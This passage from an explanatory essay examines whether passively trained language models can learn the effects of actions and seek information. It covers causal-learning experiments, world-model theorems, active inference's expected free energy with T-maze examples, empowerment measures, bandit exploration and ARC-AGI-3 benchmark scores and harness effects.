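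The network could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert tested only those. The network learned to do the same, including for combinations of variables it had never seen tested.

The network did not mistake its own guesses for evidence, as the model in the door game did, because the expert program's moves did not depend on anything missing from the recording. The program began each game by working through the variables in order, whatever the hidden links were, and its later moves depended on results that were also recorded. In the door game, the recording left out the information that decided the expert's moves. Lampinen and his co-authors showed that a learner can acquire a method passively, but they also found that the network had to be able to intervene during the test to apply it, and that watching was not enough.

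Explanations mattered in a harder, visual game. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the player won by picking up the one that was unique in the feature that counted. The player had to work out which feature that was, and could experiment by using a magic wand to change an object's features. Networks learned this more readily when they also had to predict a written explanation of each result than from recordings alone. In a variant without the wand, every winning object in training was unique in all three features, so the recordings could not reveal which one mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about either shape or texture went on to choose objects by that feature.

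Finally, Lampinen and colleagues tested a text version of the game on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on next-word prediction. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the correct feature was always one of the same two out of three. Chinchilla could then play a game in which the third feature was correct, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. It had considerable help, since it chose from a list of options and the researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar features. The result therefore falls short of showing that a base model would decide to run an experiment unprompted.

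Still, the result undermines a common inference in this debate, that a model that learned passively has seen only correlations. As the paper puts it, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The measurements in a scientific article come from an experiment no matter who reads them, and many people online describe what they tried, what happened and why. However, the causal networks in these tests were small and free of loops, and the range of possible experiments was narrow, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to messier systems.

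### What a capable agent must contain

Another approach is to infer what an agent must have learned from how well it performs, regardless of how it was trained. If only agents with a model of their actions' effects can perform well on varied tasks, then good performance on such tasks is evidence of that model, even in a system whose training looks passive.

Richens and Everitt proved a result of this kind for agents that perform well when their environment changes. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures certain diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to judge each patient's risk without trial and error. To do this well for every possible treatment, the doctor needs to know how diseases, symptoms and treatments affect one another. By their theorem, if an agent makes near-optimal decisions under every local change to its environment,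 one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions alone. The approximation becomes exact as the decisions become optimal.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to any variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe, and with random mixtures of such changes. It is told what has changed. Its decision must also not affect the environment, as when the doctor estimates a risk but treats nobody. The theorem therefore excludes the case that premise 2 is about, although Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended. They also point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, however much reward it would get for having one.

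*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that do change their environment. Suppose an agent can press a stiff switch that lights a lamp with probability 0.7. Before making ten presses, it must commit to one of two outcomes, either that the lamp lights at most k times or that it lights more than k times. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. From these choices alone, an observer can work out that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred presses, the range shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.70. The observer can do this even if no part of the agent looks like a model of a lamp.

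The theorem generalises this to imperfect agents. Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to some next state. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The estimate of P that one can extract from the agent's choices is then off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lamp, if an agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals of 101 steps, the probability estimated from its choices would be off by at most 0.09. Longer goals require a more accurate model. The paper proves that no such bound holds for an agent that pursues only immediate results, since it can be optimal even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

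This theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes must stay fixed. Few offices or software companies meet these conditions. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge lookup table with the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. Nor is the theorem evidence against the view that understanding depends on having a body or on things mattering to the agent.

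The theorem does bear on how the model is acquired, because it holds regardless of training method. In the paper's own experiment, the agent didn't choose its actions during training but learned from recordings of random ones, in an environment with 20 states and 5 possible actions. It failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but it did well on average, and its choices still yielded a fairly accurate world model. Like the coin-toss hosings of the lawn, random actions aren't chosen using hidden knowledge, so a learner can treat what follows them as their effects.

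Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose partly at random. He proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs something like a memory of what it has inferred about the rest in order to perform well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) pursues the same extensions. Nayebi also notes that the agent's choices can reveal how likely the lamp is to light when someone presses the switch, but generally not whether a particular press that failed would have worked if it had been harder. He stresses that the only distinctions an agent must learn to perform well are those its goals test.

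These results support the theorists' premise 1 by making it more plausible that a competent agent needs a model of what its actions do. They don't support premise 2. If anything, they weaken premise 5, the claim that passively trained language models have no such model, because a passively trained language model that met the conditions would have to contain one. But no one has shown that any particular language model meets the conditions, and a high score on a set of coding tasks falls far short of showing a bounded failure rate on every goal of a given length.

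### What reinforcement learning adds

Once developers train a model by reward, its own actions generate its training data, so the expert's hidden knowledge no longer affects that data. In a version of the door game, the prize is worth 1 and the player can pay 0.1 to look behind a door before choosing. The recorded expert never looked. A model that treats its own choice as an expert's would value opening the left door at 0.95, more than the 0.9 it would have left after paying to look. In actual play, choosing without looking earns 0.5 on average. After the model has tried looking a few times, training makes looking more common because it earns more reward.

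Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more frequent, but only if the model first produces that behaviour. Most of the behaviour a language model can try comes from pre-training and demonstrations. Producing its own data isn't enough for a model to learn the effects of its actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into a training corpus as ordinary text, training on it will only confirm the model's delusions. The new information comes from feedback on the model's output, such as a test result, an error message or a score.

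Lampinen and colleagues expected such active training to produce more robust causal strategies than passive training alone. Active learning is often more efficient than passive learning in people, other animals and artificial agents. Recordings of experts also tend to lack mistakes, so an imitator that makes one may have no example of how to recover. Training a model on its own attempts at least exposes it to its typical errors.

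A higher score after this later training doesn't by itself show how much of an agent's skill the training created. Suppose a base model repairs a certain software fault in 2% of its attempts, which gives it an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but the base model could already find the repair. If the base model fails ten thousand times in a row and the trained one succeeds, it is more plausible that training put together something new. Telling these cases apart requires giving both models many attempts. The SWE-bench Verified figures mentioned earlier can't distinguish them because they count only first attempts.

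Reward also doesn't require the model to predict what its actions will do, a gap that the active inference theorists would recognise. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), an engineering paper, similarly complains that research on language-model agents has focused almost exclusively on choosing actions. It cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to also train language models to predict how an environment will respond. A model could learn to do this from logs of other agents' actions, without acting itself.

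### The premise in a weaker form

Premise 2 is defensible in a much weaker form. Observation alone rarely settles what an action will do, so someone must have acted, but it need not have been the learner. The learner can rely on a record if it covers the actions, their results and whatever the actors knew that affected their choices. Otherwise, the learner must act for itself or rely on assumptions. For example, it cannot find out from carpentry books which way a particular robot's saw drifts, or from an archive what is in a file that a colleague edited this morning.

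That restriction is still real for a model that can only answer from what it has read, but it is much weaker for a model in a tool loop, which can open the file, or make a test cut if someone connects it to the saw. Passive training doesn't rule out running such tests, and Lampinen's networks learned from recordings how to run the relevant ones. Premise 2 can no longer support the inference from how a language model was trained to the conclusion that it has no model of what its actions do.

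## Choosing actions for what they will reveal

A system can have an accurate model of what its actions do and never use it to decide anything. Premise 3 therefore also requires an agent to compare possible futures by what it expects to learn and to get from each. Active inference turns this comparison into a single number, expected free energy, and favours the course of action with the lowest one. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give its most common form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

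G(π) = − E[ KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ] − E[ ln p̃(o) ]

Here π is a course of action, s is the hidden state of the world and o is the outcome the agent will observe. The distribution q(s | π) is the agent's belief about the state if it follows π, and q(s | o, π) is its belief after also seeing the outcome. The divergence between them measures how far that outcome would move the agent's belief. The expected information gain is the average of this divergence over the outcomes the agent expects.

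The distribution p̃(o) gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers, as a body "predicts" a temperature of 37°C. The expected log preference is the average of this distribution's logarithm. Both terms in G have a minus sign, so G falls when the agent expects to learn more or to get more of what it prefers.

An outcome can be unpredictable without being informative. Nobody can predict the next pattern of static on a television, but seeing it changes no belief about anything else, so an agent has no reason to watch. An agent can learn about the current state of the world and the parameters of its own model, such as how reliable a sensor is. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, extend this to the structure of the model, such as which of several possible rules governs a game.

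### A mouse in a T-maze

Active inference researchers usually illustrate the score with a T-shaped maze. Suppose one arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, either arm is equally likely to have the cheese, and a cue at the foot of the maze reliably shows which one does. A mouse can stay where it is, read the cue or enter an arm, and entering an arm ends the game. Its log preferences are +3 for cheese, −6 for a shock and 0 for anything else. Log probabilities can't be positive, but subtracting the same constant from all three values would shift every score equally, so the order of the scores wouldn't change.

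A mouse that enters an arm without reading the cue has an expected log preference of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1.5. It also learns where the cheese was, which provides ln 2, or 0.69, nats of information because the two locations were equally likely. Reading the cue provides the same information without the risk.

| Choice | Expected information gain | Expected log preference | Expected free energy |
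|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter either arm blind | 0.69 | −1.5 | 0.81 |
| Read the cue | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The cue has the lowest score, so the mouse reads it. After that, the mouse has nothing left to learn, and only its preferences affect the scores. The correct arm scores −3, staying scores 0 and the wrong arm scores 6, so the mouse goes to the cheese.

In many versions, the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(−G), which here gives 0.51 for the cue, 0.26 for staying and 0.11 for each arm.

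### Reward maximisers read the cue too

Suppose a mouse cares only about total reward, with cheese worth 3 and a shock worth −6. If it looks one step ahead, it has no reason to prefer reading the cue to staying, because both earn 0. If it looks two steps ahead, it also reads the cue, because doing so and then entering the arm the cue indicates earns 3. Staying earns 0, and entering an arm without reading the cue earns −1.5 on average. Seeking information is therefore not unique to active inference.

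Wei (2024) makes the point more generally in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a decision maker who can't see the full state of the world.) An ideal reward maximiser already trades exploration against exploitation, because knowing more usually leads to more reward later. To do this, it must be able to anticipate that it will learn something. A planner that commits in advance to "read the cue, then go left" expects −1.5 from that plan and would rather stay. Wei, who worked at VERSES's research lab, argues that the information term in expected free energy partly compensates for this failure to anticipate learning. On this view, an active inference agent approximates an ideal reward maximiser.

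This helps in interpreting an experiment in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), which ran five planners through 200 rounds each of a T-maze with a reward in one arm. The three planners that put a value on information read the cue in every round and always found the reward. The other two never read it and found the reward in 48% and 52% of rounds. Like the mouse that commits to going left, these two fixed their moves without allowing for what the cue would show, so their failure to read it doesn't show that reward seekers don't look for information.

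Nuijten and his co-authors also tried a maze in which moves could go wrong by chance. The standard active inference planner, which scores fixed sequences of actions, read the cue in only 66% of rounds. Two planners that planned for how they would react to events read it every time. In a larger game, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door while seeing only the squares around it, valuing information made no difference. The planner with the information terms and the better of the two without them both succeeded in 89% of games, because the agent came across the key and the door as it moved around.

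*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), which Friston co-wrote, connects the two approaches. According to the paper, when preferences are made extremely strong, standard active inference maximises reward only one step ahead, while a recursive version, which accounts for how the agent's beliefs will change along the way, maximises it over any finite number of steps.

The two kinds of agent can still behave differently, because information gain doesn't measure whether the information is useful. Suppose the cue is right only 60% of the time. After reading it, the mouse's expected reward for entering the indicated arm is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, so a reward maximiser stays where it is. An active inference mouse that looks one step ahead also counts the 0.67 nats it would gain by finding out where the cheese is. Its expected free energy for entering is then −0.07, slightly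 lower than for staying, so it enters, even though it expects to lose reward and the game will end before it can use what it learns.

Wei warns that information can leave an agent "distracted" in this way unless its preferences are strong enough. If the mouse's preferences were ten times stronger, entering would score 5.3 and the mouse would stay. Finding out whether an AI system works by active inference would require testing it on cases like this, because both kinds of agent read the cue in the ordinary T-maze.

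Friston and his colleagues make the stronger claim that "one cannot learn to be curious". They argue that the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes, and beliefs change with experience, so no fixed mapping from observations to actions can capture that value. For example, the mouse at the centre of the maze sees the same walls before and after reading the cue, but it should act differently once it has read it.

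This claim is correct for a system that responds only to what it currently sees, but not for one that responds to its whole history, because the history determines what the agent ought to believe. A fixed rule such as "if the cue has not been read, read it" is easy to learn, and Lampinen's networks learned more general rules of this kind from recordings. A language model in a tool loop also reads a record of its actions so far. The claim might still apply to such a model when a task involves more text than the model can hold.

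### Whether information seeking follows from the free energy principle

In the August 2025 interview on its website, VERSES AI asked Friston what is fundamentally wrong when AI systems fail. He blamed a failure to comply with the natural laws that govern how living things work. If seeking information followed from such a law, an AI designer who left it out would be ignoring something every creature must do to persist.

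In rough outline, the usual derivation starts from the premise that anything that persists minimises free energy. When such a thing plans, it should therefore expect to minimise free energy in the future too. Since future outcomes are unknown, it has to minimise the expected value of free energy.

Millidge and his co-authors accept all but the last step of this. They argue that expected free energy is not simply the free energy one should expect in the future. For the observer of the wet grass, moving far from the prior carried a penalty, called complexity, whereas expected free energy rewards the same kind of movement. They define the "free energy of the future", which they consider the natural extension of free energy, and show that expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain.

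In the T-maze, adding the information gain back gives 0 for staying, 1.5 for a blind arm and 0 for the cue, so the mouse no longer has a reason to read the cue. This sum can also be split into accuracy and complexity, as in the wet grass example, and it penalizes expected changes in belief. Millidge and colleagues conclude that it discourages exploration.

Millidge and colleagues also point to a problem with bounds. Variational free energy is never lower than surprise, so reducing it also limits surprise. Expected free energy is normally lower than the surprise that the agent expects under its preferences, so reducing it gives no such guarantee. They propose instead minimising the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires, which keeps the information term but justifies it differently. They accept curiosity as a feature of an agent but dispute the claim that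 minimising free energy produces it automatically.

Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes expected free energy as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior". *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compares four ways of writing it. In one setting, all four can be derived from a common definition, but nobody had justified that definition, and the agent cannot have arbitrary preferences over observations. In another setting, a justification exists but covers only two of the four.

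Friston and colleagues derive the score from a more recent formulation of the principle, which describes the paths a system takes through time. According to Wei, this derivation assumes that an agent's future actions and observations are equally uncertain, and it remains open whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

Nuijten and colleagues offer a new reconciliation by adding what they call epistemic priors to the agent's model. With these priors, they obtain expected free energy from ordinary variational free energy plus a cost for changing beliefs. The priors make informative courses of action more probable from the start. Planning and perception then share a single objective, which is useful for building agents. But the priors are chosen to produce information seeking, which leaves open why an agent must have them.

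Premise 3 of the argument about language models works better as a definition of agency than as a consequence of physics. One can reasonably reserve the word "agent" for systems that choose actions partly for what they will reveal, but someone could use a looser definition without contradicting physics.

### Friston's test for a language model

In the same interview, Friston defined an agent as a system that models the consequences of its actions and chooses actions based on those consequences. He added that, to be an agent, a language model would have to "choose who to listen to" and, strictly speaking, issue the prompts itself.

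The test gives different results for a base model, a chatbot, and a system that can search, consult sources and instruct other models (sub-agents).

| Requirement | Base model | Chatbot | System with search and sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of its actions' consequences | Could learn one from text, but receives no results | Could anticipate the user's reply | Could anticipate what a search or command will return |
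| Selection by those consequences | Not part of its training objective | Possible, as when it asks a clarifying question | Possible, and its behaviour often looks like it |
| Choice of whom to listen to | None | Very little, since the user is usually the only source | Yes |
| Issuing prompts | Only within its own text | Questions to the user | Instructions to sub-agents, though usually not the first prompt |

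When a base model writes an interview between a reporter and a scientist, it has in a sense issued the prompts. But it also writes the scientist's answers, so the questions give it no new information about the world. When a chatbot asks a user which operating system they have, it receives an answer it didn't write, but it can't choose to ask someone else.

Suppose a company asks a system of the last kind why a shipment is late. The system might look up the ship's position, check the warehouse's records and tell a sub-agent to read the contract for clauses about delays. If the ship's position and the warehouse's records disagree, it can look for a third source. A system that does this is choosing whom to listen to in the ordinary sense, and its instruction to the sub-agent is a prompt. Such systems existed when Friston gave the interview, so his statement that "all large language models" lack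 a future-pointing aspect holds at most for models used without such tools.

An employee who investigates a late shipment because a manager asked is still an agent, so a defender can't rule out the system's agency just because the company issued the first prompt and everything the system did was meant to carry it out. If Friston's condition also requires the system to originate the task, it becomes a condition about where goals come from, which belongs to premise 4.

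Selection by consequences is harder to check. A system might query the warehouse because it predicts that the answer will settle the question, or because the people in its training data usually did so. Changing how informative the source is can help distinguish these explanations. In the T-maze, the cue provides 0.69 nats of information if it is always right, 0.13 if it is right three times in four, and none if it is right half the time. A system that selects actions for what they reveal should stop checking the warehouse's records once it learns that they are no better than guesswork, whereas one that follows a habit will keep checking them. Either result would be more informative than the number of searches the system makes.

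### Evidence of planning inside language models

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it represents what comes later before it acts. Much of this work uses rhyming couplets. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a first line that ends in "grab it". A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" early and write the rest of the line to end on it.

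The same paper describes an earlier study in which Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for a line before writing it. The paper counts this as planning only if the model represents the future word early and that representation influences the words leading up to it.

A model can contain information about a future word without using it, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests for the two separately. If researchers can predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state much better at one point in the text than at others, that state is compatible with planning. To test whether the model uses the state, they replace it with one from a run that was going to end in a different rhyme. If the model then switches to that rhyme, the state plays a causal role.

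Causal experiments like these give mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that altering the internal features for a rhyme made larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, end the line with the new rhyme. This is forward planning, in which the model holds a target for later. The researchers also tested for backward planning, in which the model also chooses the intermediate words to suit the target. They steered a model towards the new rhyme, kept the intermediate words it wrote, and then let it finish the line without steering. It returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so the intermediate words had done little to prepare for the new one. This figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed successfully.

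*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It requires evidence of both forward and backward planning, and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It tests rhymes and also questions whose answer is a noun such as "elephant". A model that plans to give this answer needs to write "an" before it. The two papers use different measures, which may explain why they disagree about backward planning. Both find that at least some models represent a word well before they write it, and that this affects what they write.

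That is enough to reject the idea that a language model only ever looks one token ahead, but premise 3 requires much more. The model will produce the rhyme itself, whereas the mouse has to consider what it will observe in the maze. A closer parallel would be a coding agent that represents the likely results of two tests and runs the one that would reveal more about the fault. None of these experiments with rhymes and nouns tested for that.

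### Empowerment as a measure of agency

The most direct attempt to measure agency within active inference comes from Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, a paper whose subtitle asks whether the theory offers "A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?". Friston and the philosopher Axel Constant are among the co-authors. They think that the usual definitions, based on autonomy and the pursuit of goals, are too thin, and they propose three criteria:

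- Intentionality: the system's actions are grounded in its own beliefs and desires.
- Rationality: its decisions follow logically or probabilistically from its understanding of the world.
- Explainability: an observer can trace its actions causally to its internal states.

An active inference agent meets all three conditions almost by construction. Its beliefs are probability distributions over hidden states, its desires are its preferred outcomes, and it combines them through expected free energy, all of which an observer can inspect.

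The criteria are less helpful for judging other systems. Wilson and colleagues say that an active inference agent is guaranteed to be rational given its model, so any odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences. On those terms, the agent can't fail the rationality test. Explainability depends partly on the observer's tools, and human brains are also hard to inspect. A language model's opacity counts against it on this criterion, but experiments like those with rhymes can make the model less opaque.

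To put a number on agency, the paper uses empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Polani is also a co-author of the 2026 paper. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

In this formula, I is the mutual information between the action A and the next observation O. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action. This maximum is the capacity of an information channel whose input is the agent's action and whose output is its next observation. If the agent has three actions and each leads to a different observation, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, empowerment is zero.

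Wilson and colleagues compute this for a simulated agent in a small T-maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue, and it can't leave the left or right arm once it enters. The agent looks only one step ahead, and the researchers set its beliefs about the maze by hand to match the truth.

| Situation | What the agent expects from its actions | Empowerment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right both give cheese or shock at even odds; the cue gives a signal | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
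| After entering an arm | Every action repeats the same observation | 0 bits | Zero agency |
| After reading the cue | Each of the three actions gives a different, predictable observation | 1.585 bits | High agency |

At the start, the agent has three actions but only two distinguishable effects, since it can't predict how the effects of going left and going right would differ. Reading the cue gives it one bit of information and full control over what it sees next. The authors conclude that an agent that minimises free energy will gain empowerment without having it as a separate goal. They also suggest that the way AI is governed should depend on its level of agency. Only physical constraints work on a system with zero agency, one with intermediate agency also responds to changes in its preferences, and one with high agency requires social or normative influence.

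Wilson and his co-authors didn't test any language model. The three numbers describe one agent at three points in a maze, not three different agents, and its "agency" falls from 1 bit to 0 when it walks into a trap. A person locked in a cell also has few options, but we would normally say that person has lost freedom and is still an agent. The governance recommendations seem premature on this evidence.

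A system can also have empowerment without choosing actions based on their consequences. A program that tosses a coin to decide which of two lamps to light has one bit of empowerment, the same as the agent at the start of the maze.

Some of the difficulties appear in the paper itself. Wilson and colleagues distinguish the control an agent could have in principle from the control that remains once its preferences narrow its choices. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball anywhere, but only one direction makes sense. On the narrower measure, an agent that loves cheese always scores zero, because it always reads the cue and then takes the cheese. The result also depends on which observations one counts. In the T-maze that comes with pymdp, a widely used active inference package, the agent also observes its own position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment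 is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues built a smaller maze partly for this reason.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version of empowerment that measures how much information an agent's actual choices give about the states it later reaches. The agents pursued many different goals, so a competent one did not automatically score zero. The researchers estimated empowerment from text records of the agents' actions and observations. In two simple games where they could also calculate it directly, the estimates closely matched the calculated values.

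When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. They also had GPT-4o try to find login details on a hidden page of a simulated shop's website and use them to get into the administrators' panel. It succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, while the estimate for invalid attempts was slightly below zero, an artefact of the estimation method. An agent that logs in can do much more afterwards, and the measure reflected this even though nobody had specified that logging in mattered.

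These agents ran on models that have since been replaced, but they already had measurable influence over what happened next. If empowerment were the right measure of agency, language models in a tool loop would have some agency.

However, Song and colleagues also found cases where the empowerment score was misleading. On a simulated copy of Reddit, a Qwen model had high empowerment largely because it visited real external websites in 40% of its runs. In a retail customer-service test that all the models mostly failed, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Empowerment measures only how much a model's actions affect what it observes, so these errors raised the score without helping customers. To find out whether a system acts in order to learn, one has to see what it does when it lacks information it needs.

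## How language-model agents explore unfamiliar environments

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which a player can get missing information only by acting. The player faces a slot machine with several levers, each of which pays out at a fixed rate that the player doesn't know. Pulling one lever to learn about it uses up a pull that could have gone to the lever that looks best so far.

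Suppose one of two levers pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%. A player tries each lever once and then always pulls the one with the higher average payout. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 probability that the better lever pays nothing on its first pull and the worse one pays out. The better lever's average then stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the player never pulls the better lever again. Giving some weight to information gain would prevent this, because a single pull is very weak evidence about a lever.

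*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown average payouts. The prompt described the problem and gave the results so far, and the model chose the next lever while its weights stayed fixed. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 were tested with many kinds of prompt, but the only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with an instruction to reason step by step and a summary of each lever's results in place of the raw history. In most of the failures, the model gave up on the best lever too early.

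GPT-4 could explore, but only if someone else kept its records. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which transformers explored after explicit training on data from reinforcement learners or experts. This agrees with the results of Lampinen's group, whose networks learned how to experiment by training on recordings.

A follow-up, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), tested exploration and exploitation separately. The models often struggled to pick the best option from the data they had. They were more useful for exploring when there were many options with meaningful names, because they could suggest promising ones to try. Such suggestions are closer to informed guesses than to curiosity. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (January 2026) describes this body of research as showing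 when prompting is enough and when a model needs an explicit bandit algorithm.

Bandit tasks are a limited test, though, because the player knows from the start what the levers are and that payouts are good. In a truly unfamiliar environment, even the goal may be unknown.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released a test of this harder kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. No words or numbers appear on the screen. The prompt describes the task as a game and winning as the goal, but the model has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

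Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Random play almost never gets past the easy opening levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. Twenty-five of the games are public. Official scores for commercial models come from a separate "semi-private" set of 55, which the foundation made harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

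ARC-AGI-3 comes about as close as any benchmark to testing what the theorists say passive models lack. Its paper lists exploration first among the abilities it tests, because in the real world "information is rarely provided passively". The technology publication Diginomica drew the connection in a March 2026 article, which presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test of curiosity that language models can't get past. That framing is the article's, not a forecast by Friston. In his August 2025 interview with VERSES, Friston said that talking to the engineer behind the ARC challenge had intrigued him, and he called it "a meeting of minds". The remark suggests a shared outlook but doesn't commit him to any view about how language models would score.

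The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. For each level that an agent completes, the foundation compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline:

Level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. If an agent completes only the first three of the five levels, matching the baseline on the first and taking twice as many actions on the other two, its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%.

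Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on its score, since finishing at that point would earn only 4%.

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. Games that did not meet this standard did not qualify. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that humans "reliably score >90%". However, OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but one would expect a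 figure well below 100% because the baseline excludes anyone who failed to finish a level.

### Scores and memory

At release, every leading model scored below 1%. The best first-reported figure was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. At that point, the baseline was the second-best of the ten human players. The April revision of the foundation's paper uses a somewhat easier baseline and gives a best score of 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly:

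| Model | Reported by | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

These scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of its earlier work remains available to it. With a different harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation ran both tests.

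OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained most of the reason in July. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and kept only a record of the moves and the brief notes that went with them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. A person playing a puzzle game under these conditions might know that they had pressed the blue switch, but not what they had hoped to learn by pressing it.

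OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it, a method called "compaction". GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The harness used for Astra's 99.9% works the same way. It keeps the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, while the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that circulated widely, including in its own coverage. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, its maximum-effort score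 in the standard harness.

The better harness used retained reasoning and compaction, which are general settings that any customer can use and contain no information about how a game works. Other harnesses can contain answers to specific games. In the foundation's early testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness that researchers had built for a few public games, and 0% on another game with the same harness. Chollet distinguishes between software built for the benchmark and general settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair as long as the tester reports them and the cost.

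The difference in scores between harnesses makes it hard to interpret low scores as a lack of curiosity. An agent that can't remember why it tried something will explore badly however much it values information, and GPT-4 had the same problem when its history of lever pulls wasn't summarised. This argument is weaker for the March scores because nobody reran all of those models with better memory.

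Astra also played efficiently: with the better harness and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

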